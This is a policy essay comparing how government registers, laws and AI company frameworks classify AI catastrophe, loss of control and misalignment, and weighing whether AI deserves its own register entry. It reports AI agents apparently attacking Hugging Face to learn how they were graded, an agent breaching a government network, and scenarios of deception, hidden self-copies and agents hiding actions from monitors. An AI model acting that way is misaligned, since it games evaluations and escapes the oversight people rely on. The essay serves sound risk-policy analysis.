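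A low probability would not by itself exclude an AI catastrophe from the scale. Ord's estimate of a one in ten chance per century, if spread evenly, is about 0.5% over five years, which would get a likelihood score of 2. Superforecasters in the 2022 tournament put the chance of AI causing extinction by 2100 at 0.38%, or roughly 0.02% over five years, which would score 1. Hardly anyone who worries about AI expects the risk to be spread evenly, so these scores only illustrate the method. Officials would also have to decide whether a misaligned system counts as malicious, which determines whether they assess the risk over two years or five.

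### Preparing for autonomous AI

In October 2026 the British government began to discuss AI in terms closer to those it uses for emergencies. It announced measures to strengthen cyber defences and prepare for "serious incidents involving autonomous AI systems", according to WAM's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026). Narayan, by then the AI minister, referred in his speech to an OpenAI agent that had recently breached the Australian government's defences. He said a breach of Britain's defences seemed "likely, if not inevitable", according to Eastern Eye's *Kanishka Narayan calls for stronger UK cyber defences against AI threats*.

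An AI agent that breaks into a government network causes a discrete emergency, even if the spread of AI is a long-term pressure. The October measures treat such incidents mostly as a cyber security problem. Two pilot schemes had already used AI to find and fix more than 1,000 weaknesses in government systems, and ministers were considering how organisations should report serious incidents and near misses. Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the effects of AI on society, objected that there was "no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers". She added in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards* that the reporting rules might apply only to the victims of an attack.

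On 30 November Andy Burnham, the UK prime minister, told a committee of MPs that the world was at a tipping point, and that systems able to build their successors without human involvement had "come a lot closer in recent months". The Associated Press' *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026) reports that he wants the G20, a group of large economies, to sign an agreement in November 2027 on controlling AI.

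Burnham was relying on a letter from the AI Security Institute. Its scientists believed, though they were "highly uncertain", that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it. They also said there was no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*. ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns* reports that the institute had found that the length of cyber tasks AI could complete alone was doubling every eight months, and that by February the doubling time had fallen to under five months.

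The prime minister described loss of control as a danger in its own right, which neither the guide to his government's risk register nor its study of chronic risks does. He and the institute spoke of "significant harm", not extinction. His statement did not change the register. The closest legislation, the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill then before Parliament, was again about hacking and would require essential services to report serious attacks within 24 hours.

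### The European Union's code of practice

The European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, published in July 2025, puts loss of control on the same list of risks as weapons. Companies can sign the code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. One chapter covers models with "systemic risk", a legal category for the most capable models, whose failures could affect the whole of society. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this category if its training took more than 10²⁵ calculations.

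Companies that sign this chapter must assess four specified risks for every such model:

- **Weapons.** The model makes a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack or accident easier.
- **Loss of control.** People can no longer reliably direct, modify or shut down the model.
- **Cyber offence.** The model helps someone carry out sophisticated attacks on computer systems.
- **Harmful manipulation.** The model helps someone change people's beliefs or behaviour on a large scale by deceptive means.

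The code lists misalignment as one possible source of a loss of control, along with deception, self-replication, the pursuit of power and resistance to goal changes. This is close to the causal argument for setting AI apart from other hazards. The code treats loss of control as a separate hazard, but companies follow the same steps for all four risks. They identify ways the harm could happen, test the model, decide whether the remaining risk is acceptable, and add safeguards if it is not.

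The categories can overlap. The unauthorised attack on Hugging Face was both cyber offence and at least a step towards loss of control.

The code does not list extinction as one of its four risks. It would still cover an AI catastrophe that killed everyone, because it counts harm that is difficult or impossible to reverse as a feature of systemic risk. It does not set a higher standard for extinction than for a terrible but survivable attack.

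### California's threshold of 50 casualties

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which became law in September 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework explaining how they assess and reduce "catastrophic risk". The act defines this as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute materially to a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes more than $1 billion in property damage.

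The incident must also involve the model doing one of three things. The first is giving expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The second is acting without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyber attack, or to do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it. The third is evading the control of its developer or user. The law thus covers both AI that amplifies a known hazard, as in the first case, and AI that is itself the hazard, as in the third.

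SB 53's threshold is far below anything that philosophers or forecasters call a global catastrophe. The 2022 tournament used the death of a tenth of humanity, about 800 million people. Extinction would kill eight billion, 160 million times the law's threshold. Legislators had good reason to choose a low number, because a law that applied only to extinction could never be enforced after the event. But a developer could comply with SB 53 without considering extinction, while focusing only on incidents that would kill a few hundred people.

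Some existential catastrophes might also fall outside the definition. Kasirzadeh's accumulative catastrophe comes from many small harms spread over years, whereas SB 53 counts the casualties or damage from a single incident. A system that took power without hurting anyone would have evaded human control, but the risk of this would count as catastrophic only if the takeover also destroyed or took more than $1 billion of property.

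### What the companies track

The leading AI companies have their own frameworks, which list the abilities that would make a model dangerous and the precautions needed for each. Laws such as SB 53 now require large developers to publish a framework, but the companies still choose most of the thresholds.

OpenAI already warned about runaway improvement in the first version of its Preparedness Framework, from 2023. Transformer's *When AI starts writing itself* quotes the warning, which describes an AI that "improves itself, which makes the system more capable of more improvements". In the same version, OpenAI explicitly classed existential risk as a kind of catastrophic risk.

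The second version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, from April 2025, tracks three kinds of ability: biological and chemical, cyber security, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI says it is trying to prevent "severe harm", which it defines as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. For each ability, a model reaches the first of two levels, "High", if it could amplify existing routes to severe harm, and the second, "Critical", if it could open unprecedented ones.

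These levels correspond closely to the dispute over whether AI amplifies existing dangers or is a new kind of danger. For OpenAI, the answer depends on how capable the model is. The same type of ability can first make known attacks easier and later make possible attacks that nobody could have carried out before. The levels separate new routes to harm from old ones, whether the attacker is a person or an AI. A model can therefore be "Critical" without having goals of its own if a person could use it to open a new route.

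OpenAI covers misalignment mainly in its section on safeguards, where it describes how it would limit the harm from a model that did not follow instructions. Misalignment is not one of the three abilities it tracks. It lists some related abilities, such as hiding skills during a test and self-copying without permission, as subjects for research rather than as tracked categories. Under this scheme, a misaligned model is therefore dangerous to the extent that it has one of the tracked abilities.

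Google DeepMind treats misalignment as a separate category of risk, alongside misuse and AI research, in the third version of its Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025). Misuse covers weapons, cyber attacks and harmful manipulation, and AI research covers models that could greatly speed up AI development. For misalignment, the company watches for a model with enough stealth and understanding of its own situation that it might undermine human control. The company calls its approach to misalignment exploratory. One precaution it proposes is to have another system monitor the model's written reasoning.

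This kind of monitoring works only while the model's written reasoning reflects what it is doing. Google DeepMind acknowledges that a more capable model might reason in ways the monitor could not follow, which would require further precautions. A company can therefore class misalignment as a separate risk before it knows how to manage that risk.

Anthropic rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy for the third version, which took effect in February 2026. The policy has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. The first covers models that could help people with basic technical training, and the second covers models that could help expert teams make new weapons capable of far more damage than past disasters such as Covid-19. Another threshold covers models that could automate or greatly accelerate research in fields where sudden progress might threaten international security. The policy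 has no separate threshold for cyber attacks.

Anthropic places misalignment under "high-stakes sabotage". This category covers systems that organisations rely on heavily, that have access to sensitive assets such as computer code, and that can act independently and deceptively. The threshold depends on how people use the system as well as how capable it is, or, in the terms of disaster research, on exposure as well as hazard. A misaligned chatbot with no access to anything might be harmless, but the same model could do serious damage if it wrote a large company's security software.

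All three companies therefore prepare both for people using AI to do harm and for AI systems that might do harm themselves. They agree most about biological weapons and AI that speeds up AI research. They disagree about whether misalignment is a risk to measure separately, a failure that safeguards should contain, or a danger that depends on what the system is used for. None sets a separate threshold for extinction, though a new weapon worse than any past pandemic or a system that permanently escaped control could cause it.

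### The International AI Safety Report

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* groups the risks of general-purpose AI by where the harm comes from: malicious use, malfunctions, and systemic effects on society such as changes in the labour market. It reviews research and, unlike the company frameworks, does not commit anyone to precautions. According to IISD's *Expert Report Identifies AI Risks, Recommends Solutions*, the UK government commissioned the report, Bengio chairs it, and the AI Security Institute provides its staff.

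The frameworks put loss of control under malfunctions. ASIS International, an association for security professionals, says the same category includes false information, faulty computer code and misleading medical advice. In each case the system does something nobody wanted. But the consequences differ enormously, because a user can ignore bad advice, while regaining control of a system might be very expensive or impossible.

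A system that deceived its operators to reach a goal might be pursuing that goal very effectively, but its developers could still call this a "malfunction" because they did not intend the goal. The label is less apt when people voluntarily give up control to systems that do what they are told. AI's effect on people's ability to make their own choices counts as a systemic risk in the same framework, so gradual disempowerment could belong in that category while a sudden takeover counts as a malfunction.

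The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes loss of control as a hypothetical danger on which experts disagree, and notes that some experts consider extinction a possible result. According to AI Governance Tracker's summary of the report, present systems lack the abilities that a full loss of control would require but are improving in relevant areas. The report is one of the few documents of its kind to mention extinction directly, along with RAND's 2024 assessment for the US government.

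The table gives the version of each framework described above.

| Framework | How it classes AI | Where loss of control or misalignment sits | Is extinction in scope? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **UK National Risk Register, July 2026** | Chronic risk that worsens scored emergencies | No scenario described in the official guide | No, the method leaves out extreme cases |
| **UK Chronic Risks Analysis, 2025** | Long-term hazard and amplifier | Not discussed | Not discussed |
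| **UK AI Risk Register** | Hazard with its own register | Included as scenarios | Ministers have not said |
| **EU code of practice, 2025** | Hazard and amplifier | One of four specified risks | Not named, but covered |
| **California's SB 53, 2025** | Hazard and amplifier | Evading control is one of three kinds of conduct | Covered, at the same threshold as 51 deaths |
| **OpenAI, April 2025** | Amplifier at "High", source of new routes to harm at "Critical" | Mainly under safeguards | Covered, with no separate threshold |
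| **Google DeepMind, September 2025** | Hazard and amplifier | A category of its own | Not named, but could be covered |
| **Anthropic, February 2026** | Hazard and amplifier | Under high-stakes sabotage | Not a separate threshold |
| **International AI Safety Report, 2026** | Hazard and amplifier | Under malfunctions | Yes, as an outcome some experts consider possible |

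## Should risk frameworks treat AI separately?

When a risk is added to a risk register, someone has to own it, write a plan for it and report on whether the plan is ready. If the plans for floods, pandemics and cyber attacks would also work for a catastrophe caused by AI, a separate entry for AI would add little except paperwork. If they would not, leaving AI out could mean that nobody prepares for such a catastrophe.

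### Where ordinary plans may not work

Most emergency plans end with recovery. In *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, Gruetzemacher (2026) asks what recovery would involve once AI systems were operating outside anyone's control. He adopts the International AI Safety Report's definition, under which regaining control is either "extremely costly" or "impossible". If control can be regained at extreme cost, people need a plan for stopping the system, removing the threat and repairing the damage. No such plan can help if regaining control is impossible, so all the useful work has to be done before control is lost.

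Even when recovery from a loss of control over AI is possible, it may differ from recovery from a flood. Gruetzemacher distinguishes accidental losses of control, such as many AI systems interacting too fast for people to supervise, from adversarial ones, in which a system works against the people trying to stop it. An adversarial system might leave dormant copies of itself on scattered devices and restart when people switched the networks back on. People would have to confirm that the copies were gone before starting repairs.

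Governments have good reason to write a plan for losing control of AI, but much of that plan would be useful in other emergencies too. Gruetzemacher wants them to secure supplies of food, medicine and back-up power, so that leaders could shut down networks or power stations without causing a second disaster. The same supplies would help after a nuclear war or a volcanic eruption. His more specialised proposals, such as power-plant emergency switches that only people can operate, aim to make it possible to regain control, though with extreme losses, in cases where it would otherwise be impossible.

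Prevention may also depend on different people. Farmers, doctors and local officials all help to prevent pandemics, but only a few companies train the most capable AI models. A note about AI in the plan for power cuts would not influence those companies. The Federation of American Scientists' briefing book, by contrast, describes AI as involving "a much broader set of actors" than nuclear weapons did. Both descriptions are accurate, but at different times, because a few developers build each new ability first and many other people can use or copy it later. Rules for developers are therefore most useful before an ability spreads.

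Planners may also miss AI because they usually build scenarios from past events. In *Hazards with Escalation Potential*, a briefing note for the UN's disaster-risk office, Stauffer, Kirsch-Wood and colleagues (2023) started with an existing catalogue of 302 hazards. Using 254 survey responses from specialists, they identified ten hazards that could escalate into a global or existential catastrophe, including pandemics, nuclear winter and infrastructure failure. AI was not among the ten, but the catalogue did not seem to cover AI-related hazards, so the specialists had little chance to choose it. Stauffer and colleagues added AI and climate change separately, as processes that can create or amplify other hazards. They conclude that present arrangements suit events of "known frequency and manageable severity". An AI takeover has no known frequency, so it has to be included deliberately.

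Finally, when a risk is spread over many entries, nobody may be responsible for it. The Federation of American Scientists points out that many institutions specialise in one sector, while AI risks affect several. Health, energy and defence ministries could each mention AI in their plans and assume that another ministry was talking to the developers. A separate entry would solve this, but so would making one minister responsible for AI across the existing entries.

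### One plan for many emergencies

All-hazards planning means preparing capacities useful in many kinds of emergency instead of planning for each cause. A hospital that loses its electricity needs a generator whether the cause was a storm, a human hacker or an AI agent, and its staff may not learn which until days later. RAND's 2024 assessment left recovery out of its advice on AI because AI could cause a catastrophe in too many undefined ways. An all-hazards planner would see that uncertainty as a reason to plan for recovery, since general preparations are most useful when nobody can describe the emergency in advance.

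Stauffer and colleagues apply similar reasoning to the hazards themselves. They look for features that the worst hazards share, such as spreading by themselves, reaching the whole world, and weakening trust and cooperation. Governments could then prepare for an unfamiliar hazard with these features, without needing a complete list of hazards. Governments could also use lessons from Ebola and Covid-19 to look for actions that stop a small disaster from growing.

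One of the shared features, however, is that established ways of responding and recovering, such as generators and stockpiles, are inadequate against these hazards. All-hazards planning is therefore likely to work best for a blackout or a cyber attack, and worst for the extreme outcomes that make people call AI an existential risk.

### Is "AI" precise enough to name a hazard?

In a September blog post, *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, Benthall (2026) tries to fit the risk into the formula of hazard, exposure and vulnerability. He finds "AI" too vague to be the hazard. He considers a more precise candidate from the writer Cal Newport, AI agents that work unsupervised for long periods with dangerous tools, but still asks how long the periods are and how dangerous the tools are.

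Benthall shares the amplifier view that the direct hazard is usually a virus or a nuclear weapon. He finds it odd that warnings about AI have not caused more alarm about weak epidemiology or stalled disarmament. People who test language models cannot determine whether anyone could make a virus that kills everyone, because that is a question about biology. If such a virus is possible, someone might eventually make it without AI, so Benthall wants rules that discourage everyone from making one, with or without AI agents.

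A delay could still be valuable, because researchers might develop better vaccines in the meantime. AI might also put the virus within reach of many more people. "Pandemic" is a vague term too, and planners manage by writing a specific scenario, such as Britain's disease X. They could do the same for AI. An entry for "AI agents that take over part of the power grid and resist removal" would identify a hazard and what is exposed to it.

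Benthall also discusses a case in which AI would be the direct hazard. Hinton had told the BBC that anyone who wants to know what it is like not to be the most intelligent species should "go ask a chicken". If an AI system tried to dominate humanity, Benthall would study how people have dominated and resisted one another, and whether people could cut off the system's supply of energy and parts. His objection is therefore a good reason not to group every danger involving AI under one heading, but it doesn't rule out an entry on loss of control.

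### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor, who also argued against using probabilities of extinction in policy, make a broader case against special treatment in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025. They call AI "normal" in the sense that, like electricity or the internet, it may transform society but will do so over decades and through the decisions of people and institutions. They offer this as a description of present AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future, and advice on how to treat AI.

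Their prediction depends on the difference between inventing a method and using it. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electricity hardly affected productivity figures, because factories gained little until their owners redesigned them around production lines. AI should spread especially slowly where its mistakes could be dangerous, because regulators and customers demand evidence that it is safe. One tool for detecting sepsis seemed accurate when its developer tested it, but it missed two-thirds of cases in hospitals. It relied partly on whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics.

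Narayanan and Kapoor apply the same reasoning to misalignment. They argue that if a robot told to fetch paperclips as quickly as possible broke traffic laws or tried to steal the paperclips, its owners would switch it off and redesign it long before trusting it with anything important. They expect some systems to behave well only during tests, but regard this as an engineering problem, which developers can work on by using other AI systems and examining the model's internal workings.

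Some writers call catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that nobody knows whether the risk is really zero and further research could settle the matter. For example, in early 2025 astronomers gave the asteroid YR4 about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and more measurements then resolved the uncertainty. The risk of nuclear war is not speculative in this sense, because it depends on events that have not happened yet. A speculative risk may still deserve an entry in a risk register, just as astronomers were right to keep watching YR4 until they knew where it was going.

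Narayanan and Kapoor warn that relabelling existing dangers as AI risks, and giving priority to remedies specific to AI, would do more harm than good. Terrorists may use AI to make a biological weapon, but they can also find information online, and people don't call bioterrorism an internet risk. Controls on dangerous materials and equipment work against attackers whether or not they use AI.

#### Resilience or restriction

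Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, the capacity to withstand harm and adapt to it, over nonproliferation, which means limiting who can obtain powerful AI. Some measures, such as incident reporting and protection for whistleblowers, make sense whether or not superintelligence is coming. Others involve a tradeoff. For example, publishing capable models would help defenders and prevent a few companies from becoming too powerful, but it would be a terrible mistake if one of those models could escape human control. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend cautiously encouraging publication for now, but being ready to change course.

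In *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*, the journalist Thompson (2026) found that the economic evidence fitted the view that AI resembles earlier technologies. In May 2026, three and a half years after the launch of ChatGPT, US economic growth was average and unemployment was below 5%. He was less sure about the future, because AI systems may learn to improve themselves. Cars changed the world too, he wrote, but they "did not transform themselves into fighter jets and coronaviruses".

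Narayanan and Kapoor replied later that month in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*. They understood Thompson to favour extraordinary restrictions on AI companies because even developers cannot foresee what their systems will be able to do. They conceded that slow adoption offers no protection against attackers, who can use a new tool without the reorganisation a factory would need. But they argued that restrictions would gain a few months at most, since openly available models soon catch up with the best ones. To gain more time, governments would need ever stricter controls over what people can publish and build.

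They also explained that governments have neglected resilience because it takes new laws, money and cooperation between many agencies, whereas a president can restrict companies with a single order. This is a serious difficulty for their proposal, because a government has to build resilience before it can rely on it. A register based on the assumption of good defences will underestimate the risk if those defences do not exist.

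Some people start from the opposite premise but support similar policies. *AI is not normal technology*, a post on the forum LessWrong, calls it "deeply wrong" to see AI as a mere tool that people can control without technical breakthroughs. Yet its author thinks Narayanan and Kapoor's policies may be right, because if AI is not normal, it is even more important not to slow down work on defences.

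#### What happened to the forecasts in 2026

In 2025 Narayanan and Kapoor thought that AI's risks came mainly from its use, not its development, and concluded that the speed of technical progress mattered less than people feared. Hugging Face was later attacked, apparently by OpenAI's agents trying to find out how OpenAI was grading them. The damage happened during testing, which was supposed to identify unsafe systems before they could cause harm.

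In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) acknowledge that they paid too little attention to dangers during development and evaluation, were too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve at particular skills, including hacking. They now think AI agents may soon make cyber attacks widespread and that this calls for urgent action.

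Kapoor and Narayanan still think events support their main prediction, that dangerous behaviour will become visible before it becomes catastrophic. The agents were far from causing serious harm, hid their actions poorly, and provoked a fierce public reaction. Kapoor and Narayanan mainly blame weak security, and say that known methods would have prevented the attack. In *AI #178*, the blogger thezvi says he thinks the underlying problem is severe misalignment, and that it will get worse by default. He accepts that better supervision would help, but expects it to catch fewer incidents once agents try harder to hide their actions.

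The next few years could show who is closer to the truth. If companies tighten security and the incidents stop even as models improve, Kapoor and Narayanan will have good evidence for their view. It will be good evidence for thezvi's view if agents get around much better security, or if people discover well-hidden incidents long afterwards. For now, all the errors that Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledge made AI look safer than it was. This is a reason to be less confident in their other reassuring forecasts, though those could still be right.

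Kapoor and Narayanan object to the assumption that rogue agents are catastrophic in themselves, and prefer to defend against specific dangers such as cyber attacks, biological weapons and military AI. A risk register based on their view would put AI under several existing headings. If thezvi is right to disagree, those headings would describe symptoms of misalignment, and someone would also need to be responsible for the misalignment itself.

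### Counting the same catastrophe twice

If a risk register has separate entries for pandemics and AI, a pandemic that someone starts with AI's help belongs in both. Suppose, with invented figures, that the chance of a catastrophic pandemic this century is 3%, the chance of a catastrophe involving AI is 4%, and one percentage point of each comes from AI-assisted pandemics. For simplicity, suppose also that at most one of these catastrophes happens. Adding the two entries gives 7%, but this counts AI-assisted pandemics twice. The correct total is 3% + 4% − 1% = 6%.

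Officials can avoid the mistake by recording the cause of each scenario separately from its pathway, which is how the harm reaches people. The table separates the two for the invented figures and leaves out catastrophes that involve neither AI nor a pandemic.

| Pathway | AI is a cause | AI is not a cause | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Pandemic** | 1% | 2% | 3% |
| **Anything else** | 3% | Left out | 3% |
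| **Total** | 4% | 2% | 6% |

A health ministry can read its 3% across the first row, and an AI ministry can read its 4% down the first column. Each scenario occupies only one cell, so the grand total is right.

The same error can distort spending. If a new safeguard prevented every AI-assisted pandemic, both ministries could truthfully report that their risk had fallen by one percentage point. A treasury that added the two reports would credit the safeguard with a two-point reduction, although the overall risk had fallen from 6% to 5%.

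Recording causes does not show how much difference AI makes, because, as Benthall points out, someone might make the virus anyway. Suppose that 0.4 of the one percentage point assigned to AI-assisted pandemics would have happened without AI. Removing AI would then lower the total from 6% to 2.4%, rather than to 2%, because those pandemics would move to the next column instead of disappearing. An official deciding whether to restrict AI needs to estimate this reduction as well as the number of scenarios in which AI plays a part.

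### Does talk of extinction distract from present harms?

Another objection to singling out AI catastrophes is that talk of extinction draws attention away from biased decisions, fraud and other harms that AI already causes. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) quotes a *Nature* editorial that told people to "stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today", and asks why people should not care about both. Officials who care about both might still neglect one, because governments have limited money and staff.

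*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) tests part of this claim with three online experiments run between February and June 2024. The first recruited 3,000 Americans, the second 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third 4,800 Americans. Some participants read five headlines and opening passages about AI as an existential threat. Others read about its immediate harms or its benefits, and a control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* for consistency.

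Participants then rated existential risks, immediate harms and benefits. Depending on the experiment, they judged how capable AI was of causing each outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how large its impact would be.

In Hoes and Gilardi's first experiment, reading about existential threats raised people's ratings of AI's ability to cause them by 0.28 points on a five-point scale. In the third, it raised them by 0.25. Ratings of AI's ability to cause immediate harms also rose, by 0.18 points in the first experiment and 0.12 in the third, though the 0.12-point increase was not statistically significant after Hoes and Gilardi corrected for the number of hypotheses tested.

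One result did point towards distraction. In the second experiment, people who had read about existential threats rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale, though after correction the difference narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance. In the larger third experiment, their rating was 0.11 points higher instead, which could easily be due to chance. Participants in that experiment also thought immediate harms more likely than existential ones, whichever headlines they had read.

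These results are good evidence that a few alarming headlines do not make people stop caring about present harms. They are much weaker evidence about the effects of years of news coverage, or about the priorities of ministers and research funders. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) makes this distinction, and cites an argument by Domínguez Hernández and colleagues that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible. A better test for institutions would be whether spending to combat fraud or discrimination falls after a government starts a programme on catastrophic AI risk.

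Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen offer a reason to think that addressing AI's present harms and reducing existential risk can support each other. If AI's present effects on politics and society make other existential risks worse, reducing those effects also helps prevent a catastrophe. But a biased hiring program harms people even if it has no link to extinction, so officials should not need such a link before acting.

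### Do the dangers need different remedies?

The best defences against people who misuse AI are often outside the model. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of a fraudster who asks a model to write a persuasive email. The model has no information about whether the email is for marketing or theft, so email filters and secure browsers are better protection than a model that refuses to write it. Similarly, companies that make DNA to order can screen requests for dangerous sequences, whether a person or an AI designed them.

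Narayanan and Kapoor think such defences would also protect people from misaligned AI. This is plausible for an agent that breaks into a computer network, because the network's owners can lock it out as they would a human intruder. It is less plausible when people have gradually given a system authority over their finances or power supply. The system would already have access, so filters and locks would not help much. People would need to limit its authority in advance and keep the ability to take over its work.

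Governments may struggle to adopt either kind of remedy. *Legal and Policy Approaches to Mitigate Catastrophic Harms from AI* (Romanosky, Treyger and Alhajjar, 2026) reports a Delphi study, in which experts answer questions over several rounds and can revise their views. In January and February 2025, RAND asked 24 experts in the United States about 11 kinds of legal and policy measure against harms that included cyber attacks, the misuse of AI to make biological weapons, and loss of human control.

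The experts were unsure whether most of the measures were desirable or feasible, and grew more sceptical about feasibility over the three rounds. They thought voluntary safety standards and incentives to find and disclose risks were among the most promising. They ranked mandatory standards, mandatory audits and government restrictions on particular actors last. They thought the federal government was unlikely to adopt comprehensive measures within five to ten years. Romanosky and colleagues suggest working through states, companies and non-profit organisations in the meantime, and legally protecting researchers who look for faults.

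The experts were also judging whether adoption was feasible, so a low rating does not necessarily mean that a measure would fail if a government adopted it. The panel was small, and it met about a year and a half before the attack on Hugging Face. Kapoor and Narayanan have admitted that they overestimated companies' precautions, which makes voluntary standards look less promising now. The main findings concern catastrophic harm from AI in general and do not show whether the three harms need different laws. Disclosure could help with all three, which is a reason to have one reporting system.

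#### A framework for several possible futures

The Federation of American Scientists' *Converging Risks* (May 2026) grew out of workshops with the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that also funded the report. More than 300 people took part. The report describes three views of AI: that it is an overhyped "mirage", a normal technology, or an "autonomous power" that people might be unable to control. It looks for policies that would still be useful if policymakers were wrong about which view is correct.

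The Federation of American Scientists organises AI risks using a variant of a formula from disaster research, in which risk is the product of threat, vulnerability and consequence. Threat covers who might cause harm, what they want and what they can do, while consequence is the resulting harm. AI can increase all three, for example by helping an attacker, making a computer system harder to understand, and leaving people less time to react.

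The formula becomes harder to apply if AI can act for itself. A weakness in how people supervise a powerful system would normally count as a vulnerability, but if the system escaped through it, the system would become the threat. AI differs from other hazards in this respect, and officials who searched only for hostile states and terrorists would miss the danger because it doesn't require an existing enemy.

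The Federation of American Scientists recommends building expertise within government, so that agencies do not have to take companies' word for what AI can do. It then proposes five lines of work:

- better tests, and early warning of dangerous abilities
- security and access controls for the models themselves
- independent review of AI in high-risk settings such as nuclear and military decisions
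- measures that help defenders more than attackers
- resilience for when prevention fails

The report adds that resilience "should not excuse preventable upstream risks". The shorter briefing book suggests indicators an early-warning system could track, including how long AI systems can work on their own and how much they contribute to AI research. Governments would decide in advance what to do when an indicator reached a certain level.

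Narayanan and Kapoor would accept most of this, since they also want better evidence and stronger defences. They might accept a short delay in releasing a dangerous ability, because it would give defenders time to prepare. The main disagreement is over openly published models, which nobody can withdraw after release. Anyone designing a framework that works for several possible futures still has to decide whether developers may publish them.

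### Three ways to write the register

A government could give AI a separate entry, note its effects under every hazard it makes worse, or do both.

| Design | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| **A separate entry** | One owner, who can deal with developers | Overlaps with the entries for pandemics, war and cyber attacks |
| **Notes under other hazards** | Specialists in each hazard plan for AI's effects | Nowhere to put a takeover that uses no listed hazard |
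| **Both** | Covers AI as a direct hazard and as an amplifier | More work, and double counting unless each scenario has one place |

If a risk framework covered AI only in a separate entry, the official in charge of AI would need to know about viruses, warheads and power grids, and specialists in those subjects might assume that AI was no longer their concern. Narayanan and Kapoor's warning about relabelling old dangers applies mainly to this kind of framework.

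Recording AI only in notes under other hazards would put the specialists back in charge, and would be enough if AI only ever amplified those hazards. But if AI systems took control without starting a war or a pandemic, no existing entry would cover it. In the invented example, such a register would omit whatever part of the 3% under "anything else" came from such a takeover. The likelihood of a takeover is one of the main things people disagree about, so a register should have a place to record it rather than settle the question by omission.

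Using both designs is the best choice, provided the separate entry is narrow. It should cover loss of control and leave AI-assisted pathogens, fraud and cyber attacks by people under their existing entries. Its owner would track the early-warning indicators, deal with developers, and check that people could still take over from the AI systems that run essential services. A country with few AI specialists could limit the work by requiring a note only where AI changes a hazard's likelihood or impact. Compulsory notes for every risk would soon become boilerplate in a register as long as Britain's, which lists 87.

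If a risk framework had a separate entry for AI, each scenario would need one main entry that records its cause and pathway. An AI-assisted pandemic, for example, would go under pandemics. That entry would make the health ministry responsible for the response and the owner of the AI entry responsible for working with developers to prevent such a pandemic.
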